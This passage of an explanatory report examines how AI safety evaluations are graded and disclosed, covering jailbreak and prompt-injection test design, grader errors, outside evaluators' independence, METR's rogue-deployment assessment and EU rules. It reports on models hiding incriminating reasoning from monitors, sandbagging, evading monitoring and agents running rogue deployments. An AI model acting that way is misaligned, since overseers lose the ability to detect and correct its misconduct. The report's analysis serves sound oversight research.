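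### How case selection can favour the newer model

OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, shows how the choice of prompts can affect a comparison between models. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts, with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused far more reliably than two of its predecessors, but OpenAI notes that the older models' lower refusal rates are to be expected because the prompts were aimed at earlier models.

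A hypothetical example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 10% of attacks work on an old model and 10% work on a new one, and that an attack that works on one is no more likely to work on the other. A tester collects 1,000 attacks that work on the old model, then tries them on the new one. Only about 100 work, so the new model looks much safer even though the two are equally safe. The real bias also favors the new model, but it is probably much smaller, because attacks on one GPT model often work on related models and OpenAI didn't say that it kept only successful attacks.

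OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. This guards against Astra doing well because it was trained on the same attacker's prompts, but it doesn't remove the advantage of facing attacks designed for another model.

Grader errors also matter more when scores are very high. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in a test of instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The failure rate thus fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. A grader that wrongly marked one safe response in 500 as a failure would produce almost all of that 0.21%. Differences between the next few models on this test could easily come from grading errors unless OpenAI checks the failures individually.

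### When the newer model is harder to grade

OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are at least the ordinary work of OpenAI's staff rather than a collection of difficult prompts.

The number of flags can halve without misconduct halving. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, the grader would have had less informative evidence about Astra and could have missed a larger share of its misconduct, an error called differential misclassification. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the grader caught 80, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and the grader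 caught 40. Astra would have half the flags but only a fifth less misconduct.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. It reports the reduced visibility and the reduced flags in the same document, so readers can question the comparison. To settle it, they would need to know the share of known misconduct that the grader caught for each model.

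The change log at the top of the system card is useful for similar reasons. On September 22, 19 days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the original test incorrectly. It had already revised its section on models that reason about how they will be graded. The new version separates thinking about the grader from acting on those thoughts in ways that undermine the result, and it includes passages of the model's reasoning flagged under each category. Readers can learn more about how a rubric works from examples near the boundary between two categories than from a definition.

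Anthropic disclosed another kind of case selection in its early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a model checked 1,000 random transcripts of tests for dangerous capabilities for refusals and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). If a reliable grader found no cases among 1,000, the true rate in the whole collection would probably be below 0.3%. But the transcripts came from both the final model and partly trained versions. If only a quarter came from the final model, the limit for that model would be about 1.2%.

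The blog's main objection, which concerns the case file, is that a model that hides its abilities has little reason to say so in reasoning that others can read. According to the blog, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. That may be right for Opus 4.6, but Astra's more guarded reasoning suggests that the argument could weaken with newer models.

### Judgements that no benchmark covers

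Some of the most important conclusions in model reports don't come from benchmarks. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, its label for a model that could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that this conclusion rests mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts question the model to look for dangerous abilities. The model fell short on strategic judgement, original ideas of expert quality, and appropriately confident technical guidance.

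Each of those failings is someone's opinion of the model's work, and opinions are harder to check than scores based on an answer key. Two biologists could easily disagree about whether an idea was original. STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming, so a company could meet all 23 applicable criteria for each of its benchmarks and still not disclose who made the judgements that decided the matter.

The same judgements can carry over to later models. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was also below CB-2, partly because it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had put Mythos 5.1 below that level. Using earlier evidence this way is reasonable, but an error about Mythos 5.1 could affect both conclusions. To check the conclusion about Opus 5.5, a reader would first need to look at who tested Mythos 5.1.

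Anthropic has disclosed more about graders in another kind of test, the uplift trial, in which researchers compare the performance of participants who have access to an AI model with that of participants who have only ordinary resources. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric that covered key steps in the process. The summary also names the two firms that supplied the participants.

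This is closer to a clinical trial than anything else in the model reports because it has a comparison group and a named outside grader. It would help to know whether the graders could tell from the style which plans came from people using Claude. Deloitte also did other relevant work for Anthropic, supplying the 33 private questions on biological weapons and helping to develop a set of virology tasks.

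Trials of this kind have since become rarer in reports on leading models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found one at Anthropic and none at six other companies. A year later, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found none for the flagship models of nine companies.

Readers may also have to look carefully for the name of an outside tester. In the summary of its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named METR as the outside group whose results agreed with its own assessment of how well the models could do AI research. Three weeks later, in the corresponding sentence about Opus 5.5, it mentioned only "external testing".

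### Wider measures of disclosure

No wider survey counts how often developers disclose their graders, the way the 2009 study did for adjudication committees in clinical trials. Among related projects, the *AI Safety Index* grades companies, *Evaluation Cards* covers published test results, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines research papers instead of company reports. The Future of Life Institute credits the 2023 and 2024 editions of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index with providing an early baseline for openness across the industry.

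| Measure | Who scored | What they scored from | Agreement between scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Three STREAM authors | Three model reports | No statistic in the paper; meetings settled disputes |
| *AI Safety Index* | Seven named experts | Evidence sheets and company survey answers | Individual grades kept confidential |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Software | Public databases, leaderboards and benchmark documents | Not applicable to fixed rules |
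| Navaie, pilot study | The author alone | Ten research papers | None possible with one scorer |

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, organised it under 37 indicators and sent it to a panel of reviewers. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The reviewers graded companies in the areas they knew best, such as risk assessment or governance, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The published grades are averages.

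The Future of Life Institute names the reviewers, states that it chose them partly for having no conflicts of interest, and publishes all the evidence they received. Most adjudication committees disclose less. Because the evidence is public, readers can check whether the evidence on a company was accurate or left something out.

However, keeping the individual grades confidential is a weakness, because readers see only the average and can't tell when reviewers deeply disagree about a company. An A and an F average to a C, just as two Cs do. The Institute could publish the separate grades under anonymous codes, as OpenAI did for HealthBench, though with only seven well-known reviewers it might be easy to guess who gave which grade.

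Small differences in the averages also deserve little weight. OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, just below the 2.3 for a C+. The Index gives the company a C in its table of results and a C+ in the text.

The grades measure more than disclosure. The Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that merely publishes little about its practices. It also can't verify what companies claim. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, so answering it can improve a company's grade.

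None of the indicators covers who graded a company's tests. The closest one is whether outside experts have reviewed the company's evaluations, and the panel found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review. In the evidence for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute listed which tests a company ran, which organisations helped develop them, and details such as the metrics and the human comparison, but included no regular entry for graders. A reviewer could therefore credit a company with thorough testing without learning who decided whether the model's answers were dangerous.

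### The Evaluation Cards database

*Evaluation Cards*, described in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, is a database that collects published scores and shows what information is missing. It never fills a gap with an estimate, and it keeps developers' results separate from outsiders'. If a model graded the answers, a detailed view can show how the evaluator set up that grader.

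*Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the results it checked lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

Developers probably disclose more than these figures suggest. A field can be empty because nobody published the information, or because the software didn't find it. For example, no benchmark in the database has an entry for whether its makers still maintain it, but the software doesn't search for that information, and the field stays empty unless somebody provides it.

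The figure for background documentation has a similar problem. The median benchmark has three of the 28 desired fields filled in (10.7%). Much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. The median benchmark therefore probably lacks one, and its score partly reflects how far the project has got in generating them. Human reviewers would need to check a sample of the empty fields against the original documents to find out how many are real omissions.

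The database's count of who reports results is less affected by this problem and more directly relevant to grading. Only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, so there is usually no second result for comparison. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Different settings or prompts, rather than the graders, may explain these differences, but a reader who saw only one of the scores would not have known that they disagreed.

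Only 0.8% of results in the safety category come solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents. Outsiders can run many safety benchmarks on any publicly available model, but they can't run private benchmarks or repeat internal red-teaming exercises, so readers depend most on the developer's account of those.

### A pilot study of research papers

Company reports often rely on methods from academic research, so it matters whether researchers disclose and check their own work. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment for five features. Only one met his standard for transparency and disclosure. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

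Navaie found no independent checking in ten papers and argues that it can't be common in the field, because the 95% interval for that result extends only to 27.8%. Ten papers are a small basis for that conclusion, and the interval still allows for independent checking in more than a quarter of all papers, which would be a substantial minority. Navaie was also the only scorer, and the code of practice he proposes in the same paper requires independent verification.

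Navaie describes the exercise as a pilot and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second, outside scorer. In a separate test of his scoring rubric on eight papers, he reports a kappa of 0.79, which suggests that the rubric can produce consistent verdicts. The pilot's most encouraging result was that nine of the ten papers substantively discussed their limitations. However, his criterion was easy to meet, and admitting that a result might be wrong takes much less effort than asking another team to check it.

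## When can an outside evaluator be called independent?

Outside evaluators could supply the checking that company reports and research papers mostly lack, but almost all of them depend in some way on the company they assess. The company may pay them, give them access to its models and records, decide how long they have for testing, or control what they can publish. Their staff may have worked there or hope to. And an evaluator that wants to test the next model usually needs the company to invite it back.

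Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), this means company computers, office space and internal tools. Taken literally, a team that relies on these depends on Anthropic operationally. Anthropic presumably means something narrower, but readers can't tell what from the word "independent".

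### What each kind of dependence can do

Money is the most familiar worry, because an evaluator that depends on a company's fees may avoid upsetting it. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to work inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. If that group earns Accenture more than the evaluation does, a reader who knows only the fee will underestimate how much a harsh report could cost Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

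METR refuses payment for its evaluations and risk assessments. It does accept free model access and tokens for running the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably afford to buy tokens, even on the scale of the Hugging Face investigation. But it would still depend on companies for access to their unreleased models, which donations can't buy.

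METR's list of its model evaluations suggests how much it relies on partnerships with developers. METR marks 12 of the 15 entries as partnerships, including every entry on an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three, marked as having no company involvement, cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release most of their models for anyone to download. METR's payment policy removes one reason to please a company, but its reliance on partnerships leaves another.

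Readers also need to know what the company withheld. The METR team at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The last exclusion could matter a good deal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that in an earlier assessment of four companies, METR used information about architecture to judge whether the most capable models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Without that information, the new team may have to rely on Anthropic's word about this. Readers couldn't tell that from a report that mentioned only "employee-like access."

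Time limits what an evaluator can examine, and delay can make its findings out of date. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The public summary came out on October 22, more than ten weeks later. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, that OpenAI was expanding it meanwhile, and that they had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the flaws in its production safeguards. Without these dates, a reader might think the findings describe the system in October rather than in July.

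A company that controls publication can filter which reviews the public sees. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers disclose this, and add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change while the company checked the text. They also disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. These disclosures give readers a little more reason to trust the review. But readers can't tell from it how often companies block reviews, because blocked reviews are never published.

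Staff ties are harder to assess. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and a background like hers can bring expertise, old loyalties or old grievances. Possible future ties matter too. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of four outside assessors OpenAI chose in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but if talks could resume, Goodfire's owners could gain or lose a great deal depending on OpenAI's opinion of them.

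Evaluators also need the company's employees to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues may believe the two men and be less candid as a result, so an evaluator's report should state whether the evaluator could interview staff in private.

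Wanting to be invited back makes an evaluator less independent, and evaluators are less likely to disclose this in writing than any other form of dependence. METR disclosed it in a footnote to its largest assessment so far.

### Four companies and a footnote

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which of their non-public facts it could use.

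METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits after their comments. This improved on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

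The footnote lists METR's concessions to the companies. Any company could leave silently before it had approved any of its non-public information for the report. Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that wanting to maintain good working relationships affected the design of the process, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety.

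In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, and it causes bias only if flattering claims are held to a lower standard. If METR dropped every unflattering claim it was less than 90% sure of but kept flattering ones it was 70% sure of, the report would favor the companies even though METR believed every sentence in it. These percentages are invented, and nothing METR has published suggests how large the difference was, if there was one.

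METR says in the redaction statement at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. It explains in the footnote that companies also removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims, which it did not consider important enough to mention individually. The statement is still useful, but it relies on METR's opinion of the missing material, and careful readers could disagree about whether a vivid example of an agent misbehaving was "color" or evidence.

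In its *Progress Report* for donors, METR calls the same work the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may be true, but the report doesn't mention the silent exit or the working relationships, even though donors' money is supposed to keep METR independent of the companies.

### What a silent exit does to the sample

METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved their facts for publication. So a company could apparently read METR's private findings about itself and then withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part.

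Suppose ten companies join an assessment and the evaluator finds serious weaknesses at four. If two of those four leave and everyone else stays, readers see eight companies, two of which have serious weaknesses. The share falls from 40% to 25%, even though every published verdict is correct. In general,

published share = b(1 − x) / [b(1 − x) + (1 − b)(1 − y)]

where b is the true share of companies with serious weaknesses, x is the proportion of those companies that leave, and y is the proportion of the others that leave. If x and y are equal, the published share is the same as the true one. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, it is too low. The invented heart-attack trial had the same fault.

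METR warns that any company could have withdrawn, and a reader of the public report can't tell whether a fifth one did. A promise not to disclose withdrawals also has to stop METR from announcing that nobody withdrew. If METR announced this after one assessment but not after the next, readers would guess that a company had withdrawn from the second.

If a company with worse results left, METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible would still stand, and the industry as a whole would look worse than the report suggests. The reassuring finding, that agents couldn't make such deployments highly robust, would be weaker because it would apply only to companies that chose to stay. The first finding is therefore safer to extend to the rest of the industry than the second.

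The option to withdraw silently could also affect the report even if no company uses it, because an evaluator that knows a company can leave has a reason to write a private report the company will tolerate. METR would presumably say that some companies would otherwise have refused to take part, and that an assessment of four volunteers is worth more than no assessment. That seems right for a pilot. An easy improvement would be to publish how many companies started, without naming those that left, although there are so few large developers that readers might guess which ones they were.

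### A second round with one company

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess whole companies periodically, instead of single models, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. Its second exercise, from August to October 2026, was much deeper but seems to have covered only Anthropic. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes 11 weeks in which METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them.

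The terms on redaction changed too. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

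This statement is far less comfortable than the one in May, but more useful, because readers can see which findings to discount. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains, that estimate uses test scores combined in Anthropic's version of a public index. Outsiders know roughly how METR reached the figure, but they can't retest the unreleased models behind it and must trust the scores Anthropic supplied.

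Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. According to Rodriguez, METR admits that readers must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The disagreements among HealthBench's physicians suggest that a second expert would be most useful when evidence is ambiguous like this, but the redactions make a second opinion impossible.

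The deeper access doesn't seem to have made METR less willing to criticise Anthropic. On the same day, METR published its partial disagreement with Anthropic over whether the models of July 15 had crossed an early-warning threshold. But nearly four months had passed since that date, and Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, so the criticism may have come too late to affect the decision.

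METR published a proposal for future assessments on October 14. It sets out three subjects to examine:

- a developer's internal incidents, and whether its training might suppress evidence of worse misbehaviour
- whether internal agents could get away with serious harm undetected
- how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research

METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. These requests address several weaknesses of METR's own earlier work, but developers can refuse them.

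### Agreeing the terms beforehand

An evaluator that negotiates each contract alone has little bargaining power, because the company can choose someone less demanding. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, responded with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. If enough evaluators insist on the same minimum, a company gains less by looking elsewhere. An evaluator that claims to follow AEF-1 has also made a commitment that readers can compare with its actual contract.

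SecureBio follows AEF-1 and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings. But Reuters lists it in the first of Anthropic's three evaluator tiers, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. These arrangements are compatible only if Anthropic never withholds approval because it dislikes a finding. That may well be how Anthropic behaves, but outsiders would have to take it on trust. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

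Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common "AI Assessment Fund", with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money through its founding members. An evaluator paid from this fund would no longer lose its income by criticising one company. It could still lose that income by criticising the whole industry, since the Forum's members are the companies under assessment. Whoever chose the evaluators would also need to be independent of the companies, which a pooled fund doesn't guarantee.

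### FrontierMath: what people learned too late

The best-known dispute over undisclosed dependence involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. A program checks each answer against a key, so no human judges individual answers. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

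Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at about the same time, but the arrangement became widely known only in January 2025, after a post on an internet forum. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

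There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement, but readers in December didn't know enough to ask whether it had. "Epoch AI's benchmark" sounded like a test set by a third party, and many people would have treated the 25% score with more caution had they known that OpenAI owned the problems and most of the solutions. This doubt would remain even if the program that checked the answers was impartial.

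Epoch published a clarification that set out OpenAI's ownership and access. It also arranged to hold back the solutions to 50 problems so that it could compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. This is a sensible check that would expose a model that had memorised the solutions, but it could easily miss a small advantage. If a model solved about 30% of 250 shared problems, for example, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points at the usual 95% level, because the other group has only 50 problems.

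Epoch also ran its own test when OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and got about 10%. This isn't directly comparable with the December result, because the released model may have differed, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of problems. Still, the rerun showed how much the headline result depended on the test conditions, and Epoch could do it without OpenAI's permission.

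### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. At the end of the month, the White House accord on AI committed its signatories to using independent external auditors or evaluators but did not specify how the reviews should work.

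The argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders can't ask about evidence they don't know exists. Even the Hugging Face investigators, who suspected gaps, needed a third visit to see most of the relevant transcripts. A team working in the building could hear about a promising record over lunch, or notice that staff describe an incident differently from the official account. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike embedded evaluators, though, bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, so a bank can't decline to renew them.

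One worry about embedded evaluators is capture, in which they gradually come to see things as the company does, or value their place inside it too highly. Nobody seems to have measured this in AI, where embedded evaluators are too new. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". Some direct evidence supports a milder version of the worry. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and that the risk of deterring companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents affected their judgement calls.

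That happened during six days of visits, and METR made its similar admission about the Frontier Risk Report before it had embedded staff at any of the companies for that project. So the pressure exists even without embedding, though embedding probably increases it because an embedded evaluator has more access to lose.

The first public argument was about who controls what evaluators publish. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. Their concern about security has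 some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Some of the proposed remedies would weaken the evaluations. One was to have company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which would make it hard for evaluators to talk frankly with a worried engineer. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would tie evaluators more closely to a single company and prevent them from making comparisons that might show one company's safeguards to be unusually poor.

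On October 15 Anthropic announced its three tiers for outside evaluators. The second gives evaluators more information than the first and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly criticise. The third adds employee-like access, and METR, with a team of six, is the only evaluator in it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

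OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He thinks the four are good choices but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets access to what its project needs rather than what an employee could see.

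The table compares the terms of five recent pieces of work.

| Work in 2026 | Access | Company's control over publication | What evaluators could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Each company could withhold its own facts or leave | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary only, with redactions | Nothing |
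| METR's review of one section of Anthropic's risk report | The company's internal version of the report | Full veto | That there were none |
| METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | That redactions existed, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo's work at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redaction of confidential facts, but not merely for being unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

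Deeper access doesn't necessarily bring more freedom to publish. The evaluation in the second row had unusually deep access to OpenAI's systems but the least public disclosure of the five. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted it. They said they expected more openness in future. A company could truthfully describe that exercise as an independent evaluation with deep access, and readers wouldn't know how much of the result was missing.

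Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that companies and evaluators are ready to talk of "auditing". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or reject, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Unlike a financial auditor, who applies known rules to known accounts, an AI evaluator has to decide what would count as evidence and then interpret it, so readers who can't see the evidence largely have to take the verdict on trust. On this view, an insider's first job is to get evidence to other researchers. Anthropic sees the exchange differently. Because it can't publish everything, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR's November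 assessment shows that, in practice, conclusions can be published without most of the best evidence.

It therefore seems reasonable to call an evaluator independent on a particular question if it could have published the most damaging answer and readers would have learned of any attempt to stop it. By that standard, METR was more independent in its 11-week assessment of Anthropic than in its test of OpenAI's monitoring a few months earlier, although it refused payment both times. An evaluator can also meet this standard while having some ties to the developer. Requiring no ties would rule out nearly everyone with access to an unreleased model.

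Apollo's contract with OpenAI bars it from publishing information it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test, and no record of the decision exists, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. When the two reports appear, readers can check how often OpenAI declined and on which subjects.

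## What do laws and official codes require to be disclosed?

Apollo can disclose what OpenAI declined to confirm only because OpenAI agreed to this in a contract. A law could require similar disclosure from companies that would never agree to it. The main texts so far, the European Union's code of practice and the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all deal with outside evaluators, but none requires a developer to tell the public who graded its safety tests.

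### The EU code: a detailed report for a regulator

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as carrying "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet those duties. The code is voluntary. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show this some other way. Under the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026.

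A signatory must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. (The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days more if it has an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith.) Several of the required contents concern grading:

- "how the model evaluations were scored"
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
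- the access and other resources that internal teams and outside evaluators received
- any available reports by outside evaluators, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators

Random sampling stops the developer from picking flattering answers, but five responses are too few to reveal much about a grader. The auto-grader in the earlier worked example disagreed with a human panel on 13 of 200 responses. At that rate, there is about a 71% chance (0.935⁵) that five random responses would include no disagreements. The AI Office would need about 45 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number", so an official who decides to check the grader properly can do so.

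The samples consist of the requests and the model's answers or actions, and the code doesn't explicitly require the developer to supply the verdict on each. An official could grade the answers herself, but she couldn't compare her verdicts with the developer's unless the developer had supplied them.

Under the code, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suggested qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years of directly relevant work. Outside evaluators need "significant domain expertise", and developers must use these criteria to explain their choice of evaluator in the model report. It's unclear whether any of this applies to contractors who only mark answers. Blinding and agreement between human annotators appear only in the glossary, as examples of how a developer might show that its results are sound.

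The code counts an evaluator as "independent external" only if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The code doesn't specify when a fee creates financial dependence, and it doesn't require the model report to disclose the fee. The definition fits embedded evaluators poorly, as does Anthropic's similar wording.

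### When a developer can do without outsiders

One of the code's two exceptions to using outside evaluators applies when a developer has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The other exception applies when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, and there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, have no known differences that would materially increase the risk, and score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight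 benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

This second exception can depend on grading that an outside evaluator might have corrected. For example, the developer's auto-grader might miss some of the new model's correct answers on a test of whether it can give dangerous chemical advice. The score would then be too low, the new model would appear no more capable than the old one, and the developer would conclude that it doesn't need an outside evaluator. The developer has to justify this conclusion to the AI Office, but an official who sees only five samples from the test could easily miss the error.

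interface, a European think tank, argued that outside assessment should be the default and that a failed four-week search should be the only ground for an exemption. That would have removed the problem, though it would also require outsiders to assess minor updates that add no new risk. With few qualified evaluators available, such reviews could take time away from models that need more attention.

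### What the public sees of the EU reports

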